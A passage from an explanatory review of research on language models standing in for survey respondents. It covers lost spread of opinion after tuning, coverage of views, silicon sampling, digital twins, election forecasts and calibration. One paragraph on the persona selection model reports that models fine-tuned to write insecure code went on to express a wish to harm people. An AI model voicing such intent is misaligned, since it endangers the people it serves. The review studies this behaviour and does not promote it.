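
One possible remedy is to train the model on real survey answers. Ziaei trained the DPO version of Tulu 3 on 100,000 pairs of answers to 15 other questions in the survey. In each pair, the preferred answer was the respondent's own, and the rejected one was a different answer that someone else had given to the same question.

The model then matched 57.9 percent of respondents, up from 49.7 percent, and its Wasserstein distance fell from 0.69 to 0.55. But its dispersion retention also fell, from 0.64 to 0.50. Retention was 0.87 for Britain and 0.11 for Nigeria, although the model matched more respondents in Nigeria. A model can become more accurate by giving nearly everyone in a country the same answer if that answer is common.

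Some loss of spread is unavoidable when a model gives one best guess for each profile. Two people with the same profile often answer differently, and a single guess can't show that difference. If X is the profile and Y is the answer, the best prediction of the average is E[Y | X], and

Var(E[Y | X]) ≤ Var(Y)

Using the full survey, Ziaei estimated that a perfect predictor of these averages would have a dispersion retention of about 0.31, which means the profiles explain only about a tenth of the variation in people's answers. Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya fell below their own versions of this benchmark, so the model ignored differences that the profiles could have predicted. The Western countries were well above theirs, but the ratio doesn't show whether the extra variation matched real differences in people's answers.

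The survey-trained model lost all variation on a question about whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, answering "never" for all 1,544 respondents. Respondents in Kenya averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not trained on the survey, also answered "never" every time. But on confidence in religious institutions, the survey-trained model kept 97 percent of the spread in human answers.

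Ziaei also tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model. Rewarding it for matching individual respondents changed almost nothing. Another reward gave more points to answers that were more common among people in the same country, which favors always choosing the most common answer over reproducing the public's distribution. If 60 percent of people choose A and 40 percent choose B, A earns 1 point and B earns 0.67. A model that copies the 60/40 split earns 0.87 points on average, while a model that always chooses A earns 1. Under this reward, accuracy rose from 38.4 to 47.5 percent and dispersion retention fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

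### Why more randomness doesn't restore the spread

A researcher can make a model's answers more random by raising the *temperature* (T), a setting that raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. Near 0, the model always gives its most probable answer, and at 1 it uses the probabilities it learned. Moving from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7 percent of the survey-trained Tulu model's answers and increased its dispersion retention from 0.50 to 0.51, evidently because the model put nearly all its probability on one answer for each profile.

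Ziaei did not test temperatures above 1. Higher temperatures would add variety but can't undo the effect of a reward. In the rent example, a temperature of 2 would change the 78/22 split to 65 percent support, 35 percent opposition and 0.3 percent insults. Raising it further would move all three toward a third each, without ever restoring the original 45/35/20 split.

Mixing models helped a little more. Ziaei had the survey-trained Tulu model answer for about 95 percent of respondents and Qwen 3.5 9B for the rest. On the data reserved for this test, dispersion retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62, while accuracy fell by 1.3 points. For Nigeria, retention rose from 0.13 to 0.36. The Qwen model seems to be instruction-tuned without survey training, although Ziaei calls it "unaligned", so the experiment doesn't show what mixing in a base model would do.

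Asking for percentages produced too much variation instead of too little. When GPT-4o gave a distribution of answers for each profile and Ziaei sampled from it, dispersion retention rose from 0.61 to 1.34 and accuracy fell by 12 points. On the importance of family, where people nearly all agree, the sampled answers had twice the spread of human answers.

### Fewer different answers, more views in each

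A tuned model may give less varied answers because it puts several views into each one, rather than because it has lost any. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested this in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They asked the base and chat versions of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics, five times each, and had GPT-4 classify each answer as yes, no, both or other.

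The chat model's five answers to a question had about twice as much of their wording in common as the base model's, and their stance changed less often. But they were also eleven times as long on average. The base model mostly argued for either yes or no, while the chat model gave both sides much more often. In the terms used earlier, the chat model had less distributional pluralism and more Overton pluralism.

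Lake and colleagues then checked whether tuning had removed useful material. They compared the base model's answers to 50 open-ended questions with the chat model's and had GPT-4 rate how helpful the base answers were. GPT-4 usually rated base answers unhelpful when they contained something the chat model had left out. They conclude that most of the apparent loss of diversity comes from dropping poor answers and combining the good ones.

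This is a reasonable defense of a tuned model as a source of briefings. It is less convincing as a test of which opinions remain after tuning, because GPT-4 is also tuned and may rate an unfashionable view as unhelpful for the same reasons the chat model left it out. Giving both sides isn't always a virtue either, for example on the question about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. A simulated forum needs participants who disagree with each other, so a model that gives the same balanced summary every time can't simulate one.

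Tuning also changes which ideas a model mentions in a short answer. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked base and tuned models from eight families for the best solution to the climate crisis. They used 64 wordings of the question, many of which asked for a single sentence, and collected 50 answers to each. They sorted the proposed solutions into 48 topics and compared only relevant keywords, so that the base models' irrelevant text would not count as diversity.

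The tuned models' proposals were more alike than the base models' proposals. They mentioned renewable energy more often, and nuclear power, political and social change, and alternative economic systems less often. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for large tuned models as for smaller base models, though this comparison combines the effects of tuning and size. In one example, the base model's proposal was a "social and environmental transformation at a societal level", while the tuned version's was renewable energy and carbon capture.

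Peter and colleagues found a similar narrowing when they asked models about poverty and homelessness. Large tuned models were more likely than base models to suggest retraining workers or a universal basic income, and less likely to suggest reforming pensions or the rules for landlords. Tuning seems to favor the standard answers to a question, even fairly radical ones like a universal basic income. Those answers can change from one generation of models to the next. Newer commercial models, for example, mentioned nuclear power much more often than the other tuned models.

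These results are compatible with Lake and colleagues' findings. A long answer can include two or more positions, while a one-sentence answer shows which position the model puts first. A model could therefore do well on a test of long answers and still give millions of users the same short recommendation.

### How many people recognize their own view

A yes-or-no question can't show how many views a balanced answer leaves out. To study these omissions, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 Americans who were broadly representative of the population. Each participant wrote an opinion on three of 60 questions about politics and personal values, then rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight tuned models represented each opinion.

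Participants also voted on each other's opinions, and the researchers used the votes to sort them into groups with similar views. They counted a view as covered if the people who held it gave the model's answer an average rating of at least 4. For a question x with a set of views W(x), a model M's coverage is

coverage(M, x) = (number of views in W(x) that M's answer covers) / (number of views in W(x))

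Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that the eight models' average coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Even when they counted a view as covered if any of the models covered it, the average was only 0.69.

The question about gun control shows how an answer can seem balanced and still score badly. Participants held six distinct views. Suppose an answer represented the 61 percent who wanted stricter laws and the 5 percent who wanted regulation but also supported gun rights. It would score 0.33 for covering two of the six views, although two thirds of participants would feel represented. Weighting each view by the number of people who held it raised most models' scores, but the average was still 0.48.

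The scores are low partly because the researchers divided opinion so finely. They found 19 views on firing government workers, and no answer of ordinary length could satisfy 19 groups. The groups' views also overlapped, since participants approved of 49 percent of the statements they read from people outside their own group. Because the study included no base models, it can't show that tuning caused the gaps. A typical base model answer, which presents only one side, might well have scored lower.

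Poole-Dayan and colleagues, citing earlier research, blame the lack of variety on alignment methods that combine diverse preferences into one standard. They also suggest that neutrality may conflict with coverage, because models that people considered more neutral tended to cover fewer views. But the correlation was only −0.41 across seven models, so it could easily be due to chance.

The range of views in a model's answer can also depend on what the user reveals. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with the claims people made when discussing the same questions, and found that the models covered fewer of those claims once the user had revealed a belief. A model that gives balanced answers by default may therefore give less balanced ones to users who reveal their views.

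### Less randomness or a single character

Tuning could reduce variety in two ways. It might raise the probability of each simulated person's most likely answer. Or it might make the model answer partly as the same assistant in every role, which would shift all the simulated people toward the assistant's opinions.

These explanations make different predictions. Suppose that, on a five-point scale of support for a rent cap, a base model's simulated landlords average 1.5 and its tenants 4.5, while the assistant's own answer is 4. If greater confidence pushed each group to its most common answer, landlords might all answer 1 and tenants 5, and the gap between them would widen from 3 points to 4. If instead a share λ of each group's answers came from the assistant, the average for each group would be

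(1 − λ) × group's average + λ × assistant's average

With λ = 0.5, the landlords would average 2.75 and the tenants 4.25. The gap would shrink to 1.5 points, with both groups closer to 4.

Ziaei's results suggest that greater confidence isn't the whole explanation. Ziaei recorded only the most probable answers, and making a model more confident doesn't change which answer is most probable. If supervised fine-tuning had only reduced randomness, dispersion retention would have stayed at 1.22. Binz and colleagues' results for best guesses support the same conclusion. The identical replies about wife-beating are consistent with an assistant with firm moral views answering for everybody, but a model that had learned only the most common answer would give the same replies.

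Stronger evidence for a single character comes from inside the models. *The Assistant Axis* had three tuned models answer the same questions while playing 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost. The researchers averaged the hidden states for each role and looked for the main direction in which the roles differed. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters to roles such as consultant and reviewer, with the default assistant close to the professional end. In the same analysis of personality traits, calm and conscientious were near the assistant's end, and flippant and bitter were at the opposite end. Much of the tone of an online argument is therefore far from the models' default.

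The models also tended to remain the assistant while playing professional roles. Asked for its name while playing a software debugger, Qwen said it was Qwen, a language model. When the researchers pushed its hidden states away from the assistant's end, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. The researchers chose these roles because they were already close to the assistant, so a tuned model might play a furious commenter quite differently.

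Base models seem to contain much of the assistant character already. When researchers pushed the hidden states of two base models toward the assistant, the models' self-descriptions shifted toward therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Lake and colleagues reached a similar result with prompts alone, without changing the model's parameters. Given three examples of good assistant answers, a base model produced longer, more similar and more two-sided answers. With better-chosen examples and hints about the content, its answers resembled the tuned model's about as closely as the tuned model's answers resembled each other.

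*The persona selection model* proposes that post-training mainly selects and refines one of the characters a base model can already simulate. According to Marks and colleagues, each training example changes the model's picture of the assistant by indicating what sort of person would give that answer. In their best-known evidence, models trained to write insecure code then expressed a wish to harm people. The effect went away when the training prompts asked for insecure code, presumably because complying with a request isn't a sign of bad character. Training on thousands of polite answers about cooking and spreadsheets could likewise change how a model talks about rent control, even if the training data never mentioned it. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the hypothesis explains.

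Reward maximization could also favor one speaker. A base model's answers come from a mixture of possible speakers, and training weights each answer's probability by exp(r/β). It therefore weights each speaker's share by the average of exp(r/β) over that speaker's answers. Suppose 10 percent of answers come from a polite adviser and earn a reward of 1.0, while 90 percent come from ordinary forum users and earn 0.5. The adviser's share would rise to 58 percent with β = 0.2 and to 94 percent with β = 0.1. Rewarding good answers can therefore change who seems to be speaking and which opinions they express.

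As described earlier, tuned models playing Republicans and Democrats were often more partisan than the real users. A single assistant character behind both roles doesn't easily explain these caricatures, because it should have pulled the roles toward each other. Perhaps the assistant overplays a role when the prompt describes it vividly and falls back on its own views when the description is thin. Greater confidence could also produce caricatures by making each persona repeat its most typical opinion. Both may contribute, in proportions that depend on the prompt.

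*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), which studies how simulated people become too similar, calls alignment a "plausible, though unproven" cause. It found that supervised fine-tuning meant to improve personas made the simulated population less varied without making the individuals more accurate, and that reinforcement learning reduced the variety further. But the models in *The Assistant Axis* sometimes drifted from their default assistant persona during ordinary conversations, especially when users talked about emotional problems or asked the model to reflect on its own nature. That paper concludes that post-training ties a model to this persona only loosely.

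## Language models as stand-ins for survey respondents

Companies and academics have tried using language models in place of survey respondents because a model can produce 1,000 answers in minutes, whereas a pollster has to find 1,000 people willing to be interviewed. The best-known early study used a base model and got encouraging results. Most of the discouraging results since have come from tuned models, although post-training only partly explains them.

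### Silicon sampling with GPT-3

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called *silicon sampling*. The researcher turns some of a real survey respondent's answers into a short first-person description, such as "I am 52 years old. I am a woman. Politically, I am a strong Republican." The text ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the model's continuation counts as that person's answer. The researcher repeats this for everyone in the survey and compares the simulated sample with the human one.

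The descriptions are meant to correct for the uneven mix of people behind a model's training text. If b is a description and v is an answer, the share of a population giving that answer is

P(v) = Σ P(v | b) × P(b)

Suppose half of graduates and 65 percent of non-graduates support a cap on rents. If graduates wrote 70 percent of the relevant text, a model that reproduced the text's proportions would put support at 54.5 percent. If graduates make up only 40 percent of the population, the correct figure is 59 percent. Silicon sampling takes P(b), the share of each kind of person, from the survey, so the model only has to supply P(v | b), how each kind of person answers.

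Argyle and colleagues use the term *algorithmic fidelity* for a model's ability to get this right across many groups and their combinations. They set four criteria:

- People can't tell the model's answers from human ones.
- A reader can infer the described person's background from the answer.
- The answer follows naturally from the description in form and tone as well as content.
- The relationships among attitudes, backgrounds and behavior match those in human data.

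The last criterion matters most for survey research. A model could write convincing answers for every individual and still get correlations wrong, such as how strongly churchgoing correlates with voting Republican.

Researchers tested GPT-3, a base model, on the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. Its predicted votes matched people's actual choices about 90 percent of the time, according to *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026), a report by the American survey company Verasight. In another test, the researchers took twelve variables from the 2016 survey, hid one answer at a time and gave GPT-3 the rest as an interview. GPT-3's answers again agreed relatively well with the human data. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had algorithmic fidelity in American politics, and said that anyone using it in another domain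 should first establish its fidelity there.

Predicting votes is an easy test when the description includes the person's party. Suppose 90 percent of voters identify with a party and 94 percent of those vote for its candidate. A rule that predicts every partisan will vote for their own party and flips a coin for everyone else would be right about 90 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.5), without using age, religion or race. Predicting hidden survey answers is a harder test because some of them, such as interest in politics, don't follow from party.

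The result may also depend on choices unrelated to the respondents, such as the wording of the description and the model's settings. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) repeated the 2016 procedure with different configurations to measure how much the agreement changed. If a researcher tries twenty configurations and keeps the one that best matches an old survey, part of that match will be due to luck and won't carry over to the next survey.

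### Base models as respondents, tuned models as forecasters

Later studies disagreed about whether silicon sampling works. Grief-Albert and colleagues noticed that the negative results came mostly from tuned models, and that some studies had models answer as individuals (emulation) while others asked them for percentages (estimation). They compared both methods on three matched pairs of base and tuned models, using 59 four-option questions about economic issues from a Pew Research Center survey. The models answered for Americans in general and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes.

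The table shows the Wasserstein distance from the human answers, averaged over these seven conditions. A uniform guess, which gives each answer 25 percent, has a distance of 0.582.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

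Every base model emulated survey respondents better than its tuned version in all seven conditions, and two of the three tuned models did worse on average than the uniform guess. The tuned models' replies to a question were also more alike, sharing 8 to 14 times as many two-word sequences as the base models' replies, even though the researchers sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 1.5 and, when no group was specified, told them to reflect the full range of American opinion.

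The tuned models were generally better at estimation, though the two models in the smallest pair barely differed and both did worse than the uniform guess. In the two larger pairs, the tuned model's estimates were more accurate than both the base model's estimates and its emulation. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger tuned model, had the lowest estimation error, 0.267. Someone who only wants the percentages therefore gets more accurate ones by asking a good tuned model than by interviewing a base model 100 times.

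The base models look less successful at emulation when measured by total variation distance, which ignores how far apart the answers are. They beat the uniform guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons, compared with 20 of 21 on Wasserstein distance. They often chose an answer next to the right one. On total variation, all three base models beat the uniform guess for Democrats and very liberal people, but none did for Republicans or very conservative people. Their errors were somewhat larger for Republicans (0.28 to 0.30) than for Democrats (0.24 to 0.26), but the uniform guess's error differed more between the parties, at 0.325 for Democrats and 0.250 for Republicans, whose answers were spread more evenly.

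Some papers report the same kind of error as an *alignment score*, which can make a poor result look impressive. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) defines it for n ordered answers as

alignment = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (n − 1)

With four answers, the base Qwen model's emulation would score 0.85, the tuned version 0.77, and the uniform guess 0.81. The scores should be reported with a baseline, because 0.85 sounds close to perfect but is only 0.04 above the uniform guess.

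Grief-Albert and colleagues also checked whether the models reproduced the differences between groups. They measured the total variation distance between each pair of groups and divided the model's distance by the human one. The average ratio was about 0.7 for base models and 2.0 to 2.2 for tuned models. If Democrats' and Republicans' actual answers differed by 0.30, the gap would be about 0.2 in a typical base model's answers and about 0.6 in a typical tuned model's. The tuned models' exaggeration resembles the caricatures they produced when they imitated partisans on X.

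The true compression in the base models is probably greater than 30 percent, because some of the remaining difference between their groups is likely to be noise. Two samples from the same group differ by chance. With about 80 usable replies in each, spread evenly over four answers, the expected distance between them is about 0.11.

Base models were also better at predicting which pairs of groups differ most, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for tuned models. But the largest base and tuned models had almost the same correlations (0.61 and 0.59). All fifteen pairs of groups come from the same six groups, four of them political, so this is weak evidence about differences by race, region or age.

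The instructions may have contributed to the tuned models' exaggeration. When a group was specified, the instruction was to give "the response" that a person with that attribute would give, which could reasonably mean the typical one. The base models got no such instruction, only a transcript in which the participant had already said, for instance, "I am a Democrat." Testing the tuned models on the same transcript could separate the effect of the wording from that of post-training.

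The largest base model in the study had 32 billion parameters, because companies don't release the base versions of their most capable models. Outside researchers therefore can't test whether a frontier base model would be a much better emulator, or whether its tuned version would have caught up with it.

### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

The advantage of asking for percentages extends beyond Pew's economic questions. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared ways of getting a group's opinions from five tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Across three datasets, they steered the models toward a group by naming it or by giving a few examples. The models did best when they stated the distribution directly, and worse when they produced answers by sampling. Meister and colleagues call this shortfall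 the *knowledge-to-simulation gap*.

Their baselines show that knowing a group's most common answer is not enough to predict how its answers are distributed. A uniform guess had an average error of 0.363, while putting all the probability on the group's true most common answer gave an error of 0.707. In Ziaei's test, however, choosing the most common answer matched individual respondents better than every model did.

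A researcher could try to reproduce the spread of real answers by asking a tuned model what percentage of people would choose each option, then drawing synthetic respondents from those percentages. The spread will be right if the percentages are, but Ziaei found that the distributions GPT-4o stated for individual profiles were too wide. The method also produces only multiple-choice answers, and when a tuned model explains them, it again writes in a narrow range of voices.

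### What Pew found

Pew Research Center published its own test, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, on September 30, 2026. Smith and colleagues (2026) compared answers from *digital twins*, simulated respondents that each represent a particular person, with the results of high-quality polls. The simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

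In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Pew researchers report that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. These errors can occur together. If 85 percent of people agree with a statement and 99 percent of the twins do, the simulation has lost nearly all the dissenters. On a question that divides the parties 60 to 40, the same overconfidence might produce a 90 to 10 split.

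Pew Research Center's results fit what Grief-Albert and colleagues saw in tuned models, but Pew tested digital twins rather than matched pairs, so its findings don't isolate the effect of post-training. The results also fit Pew's summary of earlier research, which found that AI estimates stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats and understate disagreement.

In *How Pew Research Center Is – and Is Not – Using AI in Our Work*, Deane (2026) says that real people answer Pew's surveys and that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion. Part of Pew's reason is its view that a poll should ask people what they think, which even a perfectly accurate simulation would not do.

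### When group differences shrink and when they grow

Other tests found that models shrink differences between groups, or shrink some and exaggerate others. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on subjects including health, crime, technology and politics. The models shrank or exaggerated the differences between groups depending on the topic. They seldom matched the surveys on which groups differed most, and different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

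The models' answers for groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. This can happen even when a model gets the direction of a difference right. Suppose 57 percent of men and 63 percent of women support a policy, for an average of 60. Assigning 60 percent to both is wrong by 3 points each time. A model that doubles the gap, to 54 and 66 percent, is also wrong by 3 points for each group, even though its average is correct and it rightly shows more support among women. Any error in the average, or any greater exaggeration, makes it worse than a method that ignores sex. A researcher replacing a survey wouldn't know the overall average either, so Ratto's baseline measures whether the group answers add information and isn't a substitute for polling.

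The errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions about daily life, such as access to services, the models failed to reproduce real differences between groups. This is particularly harmful to the policy uses that vendors have in mind. An agency that surveys synthetic residents to find out who can't get a doctor's appointment might wrongly conclude that all groups have about the same trouble.

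Some of the disagreement about whether gaps grow or shrink may come from how researchers turn a model's probabilities into answers. Suppose a model assigns a Democrat a 70 percent chance of supporting a policy and a Republican a 40 percent chance. If each simulated person gives the more likely answer, all the Democrats support the policy and none of the Republicans do, so a gap of 30 points becomes 100. If the researcher averages the probabilities, the gap stays at 30, which is too small if the model's probabilities are too close to 50 percent. Verasight used probabilities and found that differences between demographic groups were smaller among its synthetic voters than among real ones, though mostly in the right direction.

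### How a twin can be accurate and still resemble nobody

Researchers build some digital twins from long interviews or hundreds of survey answers, which give the model much more information than a short description does. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies with apparently excellent results. In the first, models based on interviews with about 1,000 people reproduced those people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. In the second, which used experiments from behavioral economics, the figure was 88 percent.

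*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 preregistered studies, with 164 outcomes, of "digital twins", which are language-model simulations of individual people. Each twin was based on a person's answers to more than 500 questions. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was 0.20. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without any personal information. Their answers were stereotyped and differed too little between individuals.

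The two kinds of result are compatible because a model can score high on accuracy by giving the most common answer. Suppose 80 percent of people say yes to a question, and people give the same answer 90 percent of the time when asked again. A model that says yes for everyone matches 80 percent of the answers, so its accuracy is 0.80/0.90, or 89 percent of the human level, although it can't tell any two people apart. Correlation exposes this failure because it measures whether people who score higher also have twins that score higher. The failure matters a great deal to someone studying why a minority dissents, though it may not matter to a company that only wants to know whether most customers will like a product.

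### From a past survey to a new one

A model can match an old survey by memorizing its published results. This weakens the usual argument for synthetic respondents, which is that researchers can trust a model on new questions because it has reproduced surveys whose results are known. Grief-Albert and colleagues used a Pew survey from September 2019 and models trained on text running to 2024 or 2025, so journalists and researchers had plenty of time to quote Pew's figures. Memorization is an especially plausible explanation for good estimates, because researchers ask the model for the same percentages that a report would contain. It is a less obvious explanation for a base model's success at emulation, where no single reply includes the published number.

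Testing a model on events that happen after it answers avoids this problem. Verasight did so for 14 competitive Senate races in November 2026. For each state, it drew 1,000 fictional voters from a detailed population table, adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's current figures for party identification. GPT-6 Sol then estimated each voter's probability of voting for each party. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

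| | Synthetic voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root mean square error combines a shared lean with errors that differ from state to state:

RMSE² = (average error)² + variance of the errors

With the shared lean removed, the typical error is about 6.0 points for the synthetic voters and 5.1 for the polls, so the model had some ability to tell states apart. The comparison covers only 14 races and uses preliminary returns, so one or two unusual contests could change the gap. Verasight also has a stake in the result, because it sells surveys of real people. But it gave the synthetic voters considerable help from real data, including the last election's results and recent polling on party identification.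 They would have had less to draw on for a question unrelated to party. Their errors were largest for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, whose votes are hard to infer from party and past behavior.

Opinion may also have changed since the model's training text was written. Suppose support for a wealth tax was 50 percent in 2019 and 60 percent in 2025. A model that mixes the two periods might estimate 55 percent, which would look reasonably accurate against either survey but miss the change. Grief-Albert and colleagues raise this problem for both base and tuned models, since it is unclear which year's public a model represents. Many organizations commission new polls because they suspect that opinion has changed. Search results could give a model the facts of last week's strike, but not public opinion about it unless somebody has already asked people.

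Verasight cites earlier research in which a language model gave different results for the same prompt over three months. A monthly tracking poll built on that model could show a shift in public opinion when only the model had changed.

A language model that accurately estimates answers to familiar survey questions may do poorly on unfamiliar ones, even in the same week. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that Verasight's system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. Pollsters ask both questions constantly, so a model has many published answers to learn from, and a buyer has little need for another estimate. On newer or less prominent questions, the system was wrong by as much as 12.8 points. For *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff put questions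 submitted by outside researchers to 2,000 American adults and a matched synthetic sample. The synthetic sample failed to reproduce people's patterns of answers on both political and non-political questions.

Better models have not reliably made synthetic samples more accurate. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* describes switching to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and adding information about each person's turnout and attitudes. These changes sometimes reduced accuracy, and one estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 points. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a fast and a slow way of generating samples with GPT-5.4. The fast method was at least as good, but both produced samples that differed meaningfully from the human ones.

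Language models have done better on some commercial questions. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that the consultancy PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive. A model writes a free-text reaction to a product idea, and software places the reaction on a rating scale by comparing it with a set of reference statements. Across 57 surveys with 9,300 human answers, the method ranked products about 90 percent as reliably as a repeated human survey would have, and it kept a realistic spread of answers. Toothpaste concepts are a more favorable case than politics because the products belong to one category, people see the same description, and ranking products is easier than estimating how many people in each group would buy one.

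The same paper reports a more mixed result from the European Social Survey. Adding the respondent's country to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The country label clearly gave the model useful information, but a correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about 27 percent of the variation between countries. Results also varied widely between questions, so a company that validated the method on one question could easily have chosen one on which it works.

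### What validation has to show

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three ways of using simulated participants. In *validate-then-simulate*, researchers show that a model's answers match people's in one setting, then use the model's answers alone in a related one. In *simulate-then-validate*, they use the model to choose which study to run on people. In *statistical calibration*, they collect both human and simulated answers and use the human ones to correct the simulation.

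They argue that checking a model against human survey data in one setting can't rule out systematic error when the model simulates responses in a new one, however closely it matched the original data. A model's error in estimating opinion on the minimum wage doesn't limit its error on a tax invented this year. Researchers could assume that the two errors are similar, but checking this would require the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace.

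Testing a model only on effects known to exist in people would not show how often it produces effects that people don't. Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 experiments in psychology and management, in which models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of cases where the human study had found none. Suppose a researcher tests 100 hypotheses, half of which would be significant with people. At those rates, the model would produce significant results for about 40 of the 50 real effects and 42 of the other 50. A positive result would be right about half the time, no better than the researcher's starting odds. The two rates may come from different models, so any single model may be more informative than this example suggests.

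People who can't tell a synthetic interview from a real one are judging only whether that interview is plausible, so their failure doesn't show that the model represents a group accurately. They can't see whether the next 99 synthetic respondents give the same opinion, or whether the simulated group is twice as hostile to taxes as the real one.

The model can be less accurate in simulate-then-validate studies, because researchers go on to interview people. A simulated pilot might show that some respondents would take a question about "public support" to be about welfare payments. The researcher can fix the wording before paying for interviews, and little is lost if the original wording was fine. The model's errors matter more when they lead researchers to drop a useful question, because nobody then collects the data that could reveal the mistake. For example, if a tuned model never expresses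 an unpopular opinion, researchers could decide that a question about it isn't worth asking.

Statistical calibration makes the strongest promise. In a simple version, the researcher asks n people a question and has the model predict their answers, then has it predict the answers of N more people from the same population. The estimate of the average answer is

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x_j) + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))

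The first sum runs over the additional people, whose profiles are x_j. The second runs over the people interviewed, where y_i is a person's answer and f(x_i) is the model's prediction. Suppose the model predicts 70 percent support for a rent cap among 50,000 additional people. Among 500 people interviewed, it predicts 71 percent support, but 58 percent say they support the cap. The correction is −13 points, so the estimate is 57 percent. The correction cancels out a political lean in the model, provided that the 500 are a random sample of the same population and answer the same question.

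The number of interviews a researcher can save depends on the correlation r between the model's predictions and people's answers. With the best weighting and an unlimited number of predictions, n interviews give as precise an estimate as n / (1 − r²) interviews without the model. For 1,000 interviews, that would be equivalent to about 1,042 at r = 0.20, the average in the study of digital twins, and 1,333 at r = 0.5. Hullman and colleagues likewise warn that the gains may be modest when people's behavior varies a lot.

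Researchers who need calibrated averages should choose a model by its correlation with individual answers, while those who need a realistic crowd should look at the distribution of its answers. A base model might give each answer in exactly the right proportion but assign the answers to people at random. It would emulate the public perfectly, but it would save no interviews because its correlation with individual answers would be zero. A tuned model whose answers varied far too little could still save many interviews if the few differences it predicted were real.

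Calibration also requires human respondents, because if bots answer the survey, the formula will correct one model's answers toward another's. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five AI accounts, taking surveys all day for a dollar each, could hypothetically earn $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join, but only about $22 from Pew's own panel, which invites a random sample and limits each member to one account.

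Calibration can correct quantities such as averages and differences between groups, but not a simulated conversation, because a numerical correction such as subtracting 13 points of agreement can't be applied to text. A researcher who uses a model to simulate a conversation between tenants and landlords still has to check the text against what real tenants and landlords say.

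## Ways to recover a wider range of views

Some researchers have tried to change the simulated people instead of correcting a simulation's totals afterward. They give a base model a fuller description of each speaker, or train a model further on real people's answers or posts. Others train tuned models to include more views in a single answer.

### Life stories for base models

The sentence "I am a Republican" gives a base model little information about the speaker. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) had the model write detailed backstories by sampling about 10,000 replies to the request "Tell me about yourself." In one, a person in their 60s remembers breakfasts of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk, and a mother who bought roses when the family needed bread. Tuned models gave short, evasive and vague replies to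 such requests.

A life story seldom contains every fact a pollster needs. The researchers therefore had the model answer demographic questions as the storyteller, several times each, and turned the answers into probabilities. The score for matching storyteller j to survey respondent i is

w(i, j) = P_j(t_i1) × P_j(t_i2) × … × P_j(t_ik)

where t_i1 to t_ik are the respondent's traits. Suppose a storyteller has a 90 percent chance of being a woman, a 50 percent chance of being over 65 and a 40 percent chance of being a Republican. The score for a Republican woman over 65 is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.18. In the more successful version of the method, each respondent got the highest-scoring storyteller, even if someone else already had the same one. The model then read the story and the respondent's actual traits before answering the survey.

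The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between model and human answers on six to eight questions in each of three Pew surveys. Mixtral is an open model from the French company Mistral. The last column gives the distance between two random halves of the human sample, which is roughly the best a model could do.

| Survey topic | Llama 3 70B, short biography | Llama 3 70B, life story | Mixtral, short biography | Mixtral, life story | Human halves |
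|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and medicine | 0.254 | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.247 | 0.057 |
| Politics | 0.348 | 0.313 | 0.359 | 0.392 | 0.091 |
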